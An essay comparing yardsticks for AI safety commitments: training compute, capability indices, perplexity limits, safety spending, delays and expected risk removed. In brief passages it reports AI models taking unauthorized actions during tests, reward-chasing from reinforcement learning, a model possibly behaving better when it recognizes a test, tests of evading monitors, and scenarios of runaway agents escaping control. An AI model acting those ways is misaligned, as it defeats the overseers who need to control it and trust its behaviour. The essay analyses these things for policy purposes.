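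## Compute, capability and perplexity as shared yardsticks

Scorers need grades mainly because the parties promise such different things. If every developer promised to keep the same quantity within some limit, such as the computation used in a training run, anyone could compare the promises by comparing the limits. A breach would show up as a measurement outside the limit.

This works only if the quantity tracks what people are worried about. It also helps if a developer can measure it early, because a company that discovers a breach after training already has the model. Three quantities have attracted serious attention:

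| Quantity | Unit | When a developer can first know it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations (FLOP) | Before training, from the plan |
| Capability index | Index points | After training, once the model has taken the tests |
| Log-perplexity | Average prediction error per token | During the first stage of training |

### Training compute

Training a model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and training compute is their total. For most language models, engineers estimate it as

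$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

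An inspector who doesn't trust the developer's figures can estimate compute from the hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second for 90 days, the total is about $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Being able to check compute this way is a large part of its appeal, since chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide in large numbers.

Some laws already use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, which triggers the duties in Article 55. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at $10^{26}$, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from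 the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A company may exceed either threshold by any amount if it meets the duties that apply.

Some draft treaties would cap training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published one in November 2025 that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The draft would also ban using more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to further train an existing model.

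A count of operations needs a rule about what to include. The preamble to the AI Act includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. California's definition lists the original training run and later modifications, but not synthetic data. A small model trained mainly on a larger one's output could therefore have quite different totals under the two laws.

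Efficiency is a bigger problem. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute to reach a given level of capability. After $t$ years, a fixed limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP would allow a model as capable as one that originally needed

$$10^{26} \times 3^t$$

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a fixed compute limit allows nine times as much effective compute after two years. To hold capability steady, regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and a limit that started at $10^{26}$ FLOP would fall below $10^{25}$ in a little over two years.

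A disclosure by Anthropic's chief science officer suggests that the problem already exists. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP in training. These include models that advanced the state of the art, and many used far less. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, gave the same figure that day. Outside estimates had been much higher, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

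Most of these models therefore fall outside any definition of "frontier model" that starts at $10^{26}$, though a company that has trained one model above that threshold still has some duties under the California law. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to $10^{25}$, 机器之心 reports. If compute needs fell by two-thirds a year, the lower threshold would offset about two years of that decline.

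Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than $10^{26}$ FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. Compute would still matter a great deal, but much of it would go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. A limit on a company's whole computing budget would cover that work, but it would also restrict safety research that uses the same chips. Such a limit would need information like Anthropic's allocation of compute, which is one of the three figures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

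The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo raised a related objection almost two years earlier, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). He argued that laws on frontier AI assumed that models would become more capable by scaling up pretraining, just as companies were turning to "reasoning" models. These do extra computation each time they answer a question, which a total for training doesn't include. Caputo also cited growing evidence that pretraining was reaching its limits, but that claim hasn't held up. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points to OpenAI's recent figures as evidence that pretraining is still improving. The objection to compute thresholds still holds, because they fail when pretraining becomes more efficient as well as when it stops mattering.

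### Capability indices

The obvious alternative is to measure what a model can do. Developers have hundreds of benchmarks (standard tests) for this, but strong models soon get nearly everything right on any given one, and researchers move on to harder tests that nobody runs on the older models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a way around this. The research organization Epoch AI publishes it, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. As the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* puts it, the method places models and benchmarks on the same scale. The formula for the score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$ is

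$$p_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer searches for the values of $C$, $D$ and $a$ that best fit all the known scores.

Two imaginary models and two imaginary benchmarks, with $a = 0.1$, show how this works:

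| | Easy benchmark ($D = 130$) | Hard benchmark ($D = 160$) |
|---|---|---|
| Model X ($C = 150$) | 88% | 27% |
| Model Y ($C = 170$) | 98% | 73% |

The models are 20 points apart on the index, but their scores differ by only 10 percentage points on the easy benchmark, compared with 46 on the hard one. If a third model were tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 95 percent, its estimated capability would be about 159, between X and Y.

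The ECI is an interval scale because adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. But the claim that two gaps are equal depends on the formula accurately describing how models perform.

#### Why some models have wider intervals

Every ECI score comes with a margin of error, which differs from model to model. For one benchmark with $n$ questions, of which the model gets a share $p$ right, the standard error of its capability score is roughly

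$$\frac{1}{a\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

With 100 questions and $a = 0.1$, this is 2 points for a model that gets half of them right, 4.6 points for one that gets 95 percent right, and 10 points for one that gets 99 percent right. A test is most informative about a model when it is moderately hard for that model. Few tests are still moderately hard for the most capable models, which are the ones a limit is meant to cover.

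The intervals that Epoch AI has published fit this picture only in part:

| Model | ECI | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.64 | 132.97 to 138.02 | 5.05 |
| o1 | 142.67 | 140.92 to 143.72 | 2.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 142.62 to 147.29 | 4.67 |
| o3 | 147.06 | 145.34 to 148.51 | 3.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 151.54 to 158.38 | 6.84 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the five models, has the widest interval, which extends further above the estimate than below it. But o1-mini, the weakest, has the second widest, probably because of the number and choice of tests used to evaluate it.

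An agreement that limits a model's score would have to specify whether the central estimate or the top of the uncertainty interval counts. If developers had agreed to stop at 145, Gemini 2.5 Pro's central estimate would have been 0.37 points under the limit, although its true score could plausibly have been 147. Using the top of the interval is more cautious, and it would give developers a reason to run more tests, since better evidence narrows the interval.

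METR's best-known measure has the same weakness. It rates models by how long the hardest tasks they can manage would take a human programmer. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee attributes the wide interval to the model having solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

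#### Whose tests, and which models

The choice of benchmarks also affects the score. Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and relies mostly on internal benchmarks. According to the online profile *Epoch AI*, AECI scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version and about 147 on Epoch's.

Test conditions also affect scores. On the AECI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. The three-point lead is therefore weak evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 is the stronger model.

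Any single index also averages over many skills, so a model that was superb at virology and mediocre at everything else would get an unremarkable score. The pace of progress can differ between skills too. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

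Finally, the score comes too late if a limit applies only to released models, because a company can already use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Such a limit would have missed the unreleased model that Anthropic had in November 2026, which scored 186.3, almost seven points above Fable 5.2.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and, before each token, gives a probability for every token that might come next. The log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, is

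$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity itself is $e^L$. Raschka illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | $-\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|
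| really | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| like | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| chocolate | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average | | 0.77 |

The log-perplexity is 0.77 and the perplexity about 2.15, so the model's uncertainty about each token is about the same as in a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

#### Pachocki's proposal

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for the industry. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* includes the company's scores back to GPT-3.5, although companies normally keep such scores secret. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the models did not see in training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

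| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |

(The percentages are $e^{-L}$, a geometric average.)

Pachocki argues that benchmarks go out of date while perplexity stays informative. Almost no tests are useful for both GPT-2 and GPT-4, but both models predict text, so perplexity can still compare them. A developer can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, which gives earlier warning than a test of the finished model.

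Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. He expects further major abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He did not propose a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

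That uncertainty makes a limit hard to choose, because a limit of 0.70 might come just before a dangerous ability appears or well after it. Pachocki himself says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that perplexity and mathematical ability may have improved together partly because everything about the models was improving.

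The timing would be just as hard to predict. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. 机器之心 reports that the ECI had not sped up by nearly as much. A given drop in perplexity therefore doesn't reliably bring the same gain in capability.

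#### Datasets, tokenizers and the unknown floor

Pachocki lists four difficulties with using perplexity as a yardstick, which Mint's *Explained* summarizes. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Developers use different test data and training mixtures, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

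The share of avoidable error that an improvement removes depends on the floor, which is unknown. A model that goes from 0.90 to 0.70 has removed half of its avoidable error if the floor is 0.50, and 80 percent if the floor is 0.65.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, raised a further problem: companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a 20-byte passage a total probability of 1 in 1,000. One divides it into three tokens and the other into four. Their log-perplexities are 2.30 and 1.73, although they predicted the passage equally well. Suleyman suggested bits per byte as a remedy:

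$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 (\text{probability of the whole passage})}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

Both models then score 0.50.

Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible in at least one case. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text and got 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, as thezvi reports. The two companies use the same tokenizer. Such comparisons are unusual. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, for example, has a loss of 0.237, but Anthropic used its own data and units, so the figure doesn't mean Fable 5.2 predicts text three times as well as GPT-6.2 Astra.

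### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered Pachocki on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, chiefly because it doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's own models provide his best example:

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
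| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on AECI. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses but AECI scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

The example is strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had already conceded the point about reasoning and had asked for limits based on "other measurements" too. There is also a case for stopping GPT-4.5 first. It lacked o3's large-scale reasoning training, and a company that added that training would probably have ended up with a stronger model than o3. Loss is a bad way to rank finished models, but it may be a better guide to what a company could make out of an unfinished one.

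Kaplan's second argument is that a limit on pretraining could make models less safe, because companies would have a reason to apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. In reinforcement learning, one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase points instead of doing the task. He cites an automated test of misaligned behavior in which lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent Claude models, had the highest score (3.19), followed by Sonnet 5.5 (3.10), Opus 5.5 (2.79) and Fable 5.2 (2.67).

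Kaplan accepts that four models are limited evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better when observed. There is also contrary evidence from 机器之心, which reports that as their loss falls, OpenAI's models can do more tasks without written reasoning, leaving monitors with less to read. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models can improve too.

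He also thinks loss is easy to manipulate, because a developer could make it look worse at almost no commercial cost, whereas a worse capability score usually means a worse product.

Kaplan would therefore keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures:

- a capability score for the finished model, such as the ECI
- tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far humans remain involved

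Outside evaluators working inside each company would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Companies would also wait a set number of days before using a new model to develop its successors.

Using several measures brings back the problem of how to weight and average them. A simpler rule would require a company to stop when it crosses any one of the limits, though the parties would then have to agree on each limit separately.

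### Danger and safeguards

Training compute, the ECI and perplexity all describe how dangerous a model might be, but not how well anyone has safeguarded it. Two companies with identical models would get the same result on all three measures, even if one guarded the weights closely and monitored for misuse while the other let any employee copy the weights and didn't monitor at all.

A scale built on compute, capability or perplexity can compare promises to hold back, but it would not measure most of the commitments that companies and governments have made. All four layers of the White House accord concern controls and the people who check them. OpenAI's security work during its September pause would not have changed any model's score either.

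Pachocki's proposal accounts for safeguards, because the limit no longer applies once monitoring reaches the milestone. Developers can already measure the limit's metric, log-perplexity, to three decimal places, but nobody has defined the milestone or said how to tell when a company has reached it. If each company decides this for itself, two companies with the same limit could have made very different commitments.

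Some measures of safeguards exist. Anthropic now reports how well it oversees the actions of AI agents on its own systems, alongside its figures on compute and on AI's share of research. Kaplan's tests of whether models can evade monitoring are closer to what an agreement would need, because the result depends on both the model and the monitor. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 attempts by one model but only 80 by its successor, the risk has grown relative to the safeguard, and a better monitor could restore the 95. To compare two companies this way, an evaluator would have to give both models the same tasks and test each against the monitor its developer actually uses.

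## Measuring commitments by their cost or by the risk they remove

Even a perfect test of monitoring would not let us compare a good monitor with a six-week delay or an outside audit. In principle, we could compare all three by how much they cost the party that commits to them, or by how much risk they remove. Economists have long worked on both measures in climate policy, where countries also promise very different things.

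### How economists compare climate pledges

By 2015, governments had pledged emissions cuts measured against past or forecast levels, peak years for emissions, renewable power targets and efficiency programs. Aldy and Pizer (2016), in *Alternative Metrics for Comparing Domestic Climate Change Mitigation Efforts*, looked for ways to compare the effort behind these pledges. They define effort as a "determined action or policy deviation from its status quo" that a country takes to reduce emissions. Under this definition, a fall in emissions caused by economic collapse does not count as effort.

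They want a measure to meet four principles:

- *Comprehensive*: it captures everything a country does to cut emissions, and nothing else.
- *Measurable*: it rests on things that other countries can observe, preferably both before and after the fact.
- *Replicable*: an outsider with the same inputs and public information gets the same number.
- *Universal*: it works for as many countries as possible.

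They then judge six measures, which fall into three families:

| Family | Measure | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Level compared with a past year | Easy to observe | Changes with the economy as well as with policy |
| Emissions | Emissions per unit of GDP | Doesn't penalize growth | Tends to fall in growing economies anyway |
| Emissions | Cut compared with a forecast | Closest to effort in this family | Somebody has to guess what would have happened |
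| Prices | Carbon price | Shows the effort per ton | Ignores how many tons the country cuts |
| Prices | Energy prices and taxes | Include the effect of offsetting tax cuts | Miss regulations, and vary with local supplies |
| Costs | Cost of the cuts as a share of national income | Best single measure of effort | Needs elaborate models on which experts disagree |

Measures that are easy to observe are poor indicators of effort. Good measures of effort require a model of what would happen without the policy, and few such models cover more than about ten countries. Aldy and Pizer therefore recommend using several measures together, as economists do when they judge an economy by its GDP, unemployment and interest rates.

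Pizer, Aldy and Akimoto (2015), in *Comparing Emissions Mitigation Efforts across Countries*, applied several of these measures to the pledges made before the Paris climate summit. (They also merged "measurable" and "replicable" into one principle.) The figures are for each party's own target year:

| | United States (2025) | European Union (2030) | China (2030) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut compared with forecast emissions | 31% | 42% | About 0 |
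| Cost of the last ton avoided | $64 | $166 | 0 |
| Total cost as a share of GDP | 0.39% | 0.82% | About 0 |

The EU comes first on every row, but by different margins. Its cut is about a third larger than the American one, its total cost about twice as large, and its cost per ton 2.6 times as large. Part of the gap between the two cuts comes from their target years. In 2025 the American cut would be 31 percent and the European one 30 percent, and in 2030 they would be 36 and 42 percent.

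China's zeros depend on a forecast, and Pizer and colleagues warn that China's effort could look greater under other assumptions about its growth. Aldy and Pizer also cite a study of the 2009 Copenhagen pledges in which the ranking of countries depended on whether the analysts used carbon prices or economic costs.

### The equivalents in AI

| Climate measure | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|
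| Emissions level | Training compute, a capability score or perplexity |
| Cut compared with a forecast | Expected harm removed |
| Carbon price | Extra cost per unit of AI use |
| Total cost as a share of GDP | Safety spending, lost revenue or delay, relative to the company's size |

Compute, capability and perplexity are poor measures of effort for the same reason emissions levels are. A developer may stay under a compute limit because it can't get enough chips, just as a country may meet an emissions target because of a recession.

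Price-based measures have the weakest equivalent in AI safety. Nobody trades AI risk, so there is no common price to observe, or to bargain over as some economists have proposed for carbon. The nearest equivalent may be the running cost of a safeguard. OpenAI says its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it monitors (Heath 2026, *Will Anthropic slow down?*). Like a carbon price, this figure gives the burden per unit but not the total. If OpenAI monitored a quarter of its internal use, monitoring would add 5 percent to the computing cost of that use as a whole.

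Costs have the most direct equivalents, and companies already cite three kinds: resources they give to safety, revenue they give up, and time.

### Safety spending, compute and staff

In October 2023, a group of researchers including the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known proposal for a spending share. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

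A few months earlier, OpenAI had promised to give 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. The company dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The 20 percent was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's compute grew tenfold over the next four years, the promised amount would be 2 percent of the new total. A commitment to spend a third of each year's budget would grow with the company.

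Companies' recent disclosures are mostly about staff. After Anthropic's models took unauthorized actions during tests, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing new features. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria. In November, Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and protection work, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

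Comparing these numbers with a one-third target requires knowing how many engineers Anthropic has, how long the transfers last, and how many people already worked on safety. A company that moved 20 of its 60 engineers would be making a larger effort than one that moved 150 out of several thousand.

Measuring commitments by cost also requires deciding what counts as safety spending. Protecting model weights keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, but it also protects the company's most valuable property, so a company with no interest in safety would still pay for some of it. Research that makes a model follow instructions reliably is both safety work and product development. If a developer counts all such work, it can meet a commitment to spend a third of its budget on safety by relabeling what it already does.

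Climate economists use the term "fiscal cushioning" for a similar trick, in which a government introduces a carbon tax and quietly lowers other taxes on the companies that pay it. An AI company could similarly announce a new safety team while cutting safety work elsewhere. An auditor would therefore need the whole budget for several years, with safety defined the same way throughout.

### Revenue forgone

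In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude and decided not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars".

That estimate assumes that an earlier release of Claude would have had something like ChatGPT's success, but a startup of about 50 people might have been unable to serve so many users. Holding Claude back also led many people in AI safety to trust Anthropic, and such a reputation helps in hiring and in selling to cautious customers. The net cost could therefore be much lower than billions, or even negative. Aldy and Pizer also allow for negative costs in climate policy, since a country that abolishes fuel subsidies may cut emissions and grow faster.

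Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but he gave no total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus says safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has a reason to stress its sacrifices to the public and minimize them to shareholders, so a scorer should compare both accounts.

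A rough estimate of what Anthropic's recent six-week delay will cost shows how uncertain such figures are. According to thezvi, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, about 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. If the company's whole growth curve had been six weeks behind, revenue for that quarter would have been about $2.6 billion lower. This probably overestimates the cost of the delay, because the company kept selling its existing models and released new ones in September and November. It would be an underestimate if customers left for a competitor and never came back.

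The stock market's reaction is inconclusive. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on a personal blog, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

### Delay

Measuring a commitment's cost by the delay it causes, rather than in money, avoids having to estimate lost sales. But six weeks meant much less progress in 2023 than in 2026. One way to allow for this is to convert the delay into the capability gain that would normally take that long.

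Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the models that set a new record on its capability index (the ECI) after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The record rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. At 14 points a year, a delay of $d$ days is worth

$$14 \times \frac{d}{365}$$

points, which gives 1.6 for Anthropic's six weeks. The same formula can be applied to other delays:

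| Delay | Days | ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial wait before a new model helps build its successors | 14 | 0.5 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 42 | At least 1.6 |
| Legal waiting period that Amodei proposes for all frontier developers | 60 to 90 | 2.3 to 3.5 |
| Anthropic's holding back of its Mythos model, February to June 2026 | About 120 | About 4.6 |

The conversion for the pretraining delay assumes that every later step slips by the full six weeks, that Anthropic advances at the same pace as the record, and that nothing it does during the delay lets it catch up. The last assumption is doubtful, since UA.News reports that research and development continued on a smaller scale. The Mythos figure is even more doubtful as a measure of slower progress, because a company can keep learning from a model it doesn't sell.

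The trend may have changed. Epoch AI's line ends with Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026. None of the models it lists from then until mid-August beat that score, although the line had risen to about 164.5 by then. But in September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and METR later estimated Anthropic's pace at about double the previous year's on some tasks. Six weeks would amount to 3.2 points at 28 points a year, or 0.7 at the old rate of 6 points a year.

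Whichever rate is right, 1.6 points is small next to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's 90 percent prediction interval for a record-setting model released on December 3, 2026, runs from 165.2 to 175.0, so nobody could tell from the next Claude model's score whether the delay had happened.

Outsiders can't check the dates either. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date in November and only Anthropic will see when pretraining begins. The post adds that in October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, the company's prospectus had mentioned a delay of "more than a month". This appears to be the same delay, in which case a scorer should count it once. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could verify the dates if their access covers training plans.

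Even a verified delay measures what Anthropic gave up, which can be more than the world gained. Suppose Anthropic would have been first to reach some dangerous capability and a competitor is two weeks behind. If Anthropic waits six weeks, the capability is delayed by only two weeks.

How a developer uses the time also matters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2026), wants companies to use it for "serious preventative controls", which he thinks are still missing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On her view, a company that met the standards in two weeks would have done as well as one that needed ten. Anthropic's delay partly fits this view, because Amodei has said the company may extend it if the work isn't far enough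 along.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment. Six weeks is between 6 and 12 percent of that time.

### Why a high cost can mean waste

Germany's subsidies for renewable power show that a higher cost doesn't always bring a greater benefit. Around 2010, avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide cost about €62 through the wind subsidy and about €540 through the solar subsidy, according to figures Aldy and Pizer cite. Measured by cost per ton, solar represented almost nine times as much effort, but a ton avoided through either subsidy benefited the atmosphere equally. Aldy and Pizer say that the high solar figure could reflect significant effort, poor effectiveness or both, and that the study behind it found a bit of both.

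The filters that screen an AI model's inputs and outputs are a similar example. In early 2025, Anthropic described a filter that cut the success rate of automated attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, but added 23.7 percent to the computing cost. In January 2026, the company described a newer version that added only about 1 percent and, by its own account, withstood attacks better. On a scale based on cost, switching to the newer filter would lower Anthropic's score by more than 90 percent.

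A company that wanted a high score on such a scale would have a reason to keep the expensive filter. For climate policy, Pizer and colleagues suggest a partial remedy of calculating the lowest cost of achieving the same emissions cut and publishing it next to the actual cost. Someone rating AI developers could do the same where several use the same type of safeguard. If one developer uses 20 percent of its compute on monitoring and another catches as many attacks with 2 percent, the rater would credit both with 2 percent.

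A commitment's cost matters to a competitor deciding whether to match it, and a costly promise is better evidence of sincerity than a free one. For people who care about their own safety, the risk the commitment removes matters more.

### Calculating the risk removed

The expected harm from a set of possible disasters is the probability of each one multiplied by the harm it would cause, added up over all of them. The risk that a commitment removes is the difference between the total without it and the total with it:

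$$\Delta R = \sum_s p_s h_s - \sum_s p'_s h'_s$$

Here $p_s$ and $h_s$ are the probability and harm of scenario $s$ without the commitment, and $p'_s$ and $h'_s$ are the same quantities with it.

Two scenarios with invented probabilities show how this works. In the first, there is a 2 percent chance each year that criminals steal a model's weights and use them for a cyberattack that does $100 billion in damage. In the second, there is a 1 percent chance each year that a group of AI agents escapes control and takes over computers across the internet, doing $300 billion in damage. The $300 billion figure is based on Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents could soon do this and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year from theft and $3 billion a year from runaway agents.

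Now suppose that three commitments would reduce the probabilities by these shares:

| Commitment | Cut in the chance of theft | Cut in the chance of runaway agents | Risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | 10% | 20% | $0.8 billion |
| Delay used for alignment work | 5% | 30% | $1.0 billion |
| Stronger weight security | 60% | 0 | $1.2 billion |

For the audit, 10 percent of $2 billion is $0.2 billion and 20 percent of $3 billion is $0.6 billion, for a total of $0.8 billion.

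Weight security comes first, but nobody really knows the chance of runaway agents. The next table changes that one number and leaves everything else as it was:

| Yearly chance of runaway agents | Audit | Delay | Weight security | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $0.35 billion | $0.33 billion | $1.2 billion | Security, audit, delay |
| 1% | $0.8 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion | Security, delay, audit |
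| 2% | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $1.2 billion | Delay, audit, security |

Weight security falls from first place to last when the chance goes from 1 to 2 percent, and two careful analysts' estimates could easily differ by that much. The delay overtakes it at about 1.2 percent and the audit at about 1.7 percent.

Once costs are included, each of the three commitments can rank first on a reasonable scale. If the audit costs $5 million, weight security $100 million and the delay $1 billion, then at a 1 percent chance of runaway agents, the delay costs the most, weight security removes the most risk, and the audit removes the most risk per dollar spent ($160, compared with $12 for weight security and $1 for the delay).

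A scorer also can't just add the results. If a company adopts both the audit and the stronger security, and the two work independently, the chance of theft falls by 64 percent, since $1 - 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.64$. Adding the separate cuts would give 70 percent. The second commitment always seems to achieve less than it would have alone, so the credit each one gets depends on which the scorer counts first.

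Some commitments might increase risk. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone who shares that concern could give one company's long delay a negative score if the delay let a more reckless developer take the lead.

The choice of scenarios can affect the result more than any of these numbers. Suppose the analyst adds human extinction with a chance of 1 in 10,000, and values 8 billion lives at $10 million each. The expected harm from extinction is then $8 trillion, 1,600 times as much as from the other two scenarios combined. A commitment that reduced the chance of extinction by a relative 0.01% would be worth $0.8 billion, as much as the audit's entire benefit in the first table. Including extinction therefore lets a guess about a tiny probability decide the ranking, though excluding it treats the worst outcome as impossible.

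### Risk limits and the spread of expert estimates

If analysts could estimate risk well enough, developers could all promise to keep the yearly chance of a disaster of a given size below the same limit. Each could choose its own mix of audits, delays and security, and a scorer would only have to check whether the risk was below the limit. Nuclear power regulators already work this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

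Proposals for AI differ in how directly such a limit should govern decisions. Stuart Russell would require developers to prove that the risk of loss of control is no more than one in a hundred million a year. In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that developers set a limit on risk and use it to work out which capabilities are too dangerous without more safeguards. Developers would then base most decisions on tests for those capabilities, because estimates of risk are still too unreliable to use directly. This second plan seems more workable for now, but it would require developers to set acceptable probabilities, which Stelling and colleagues found in none of the twelve frameworks they studied.

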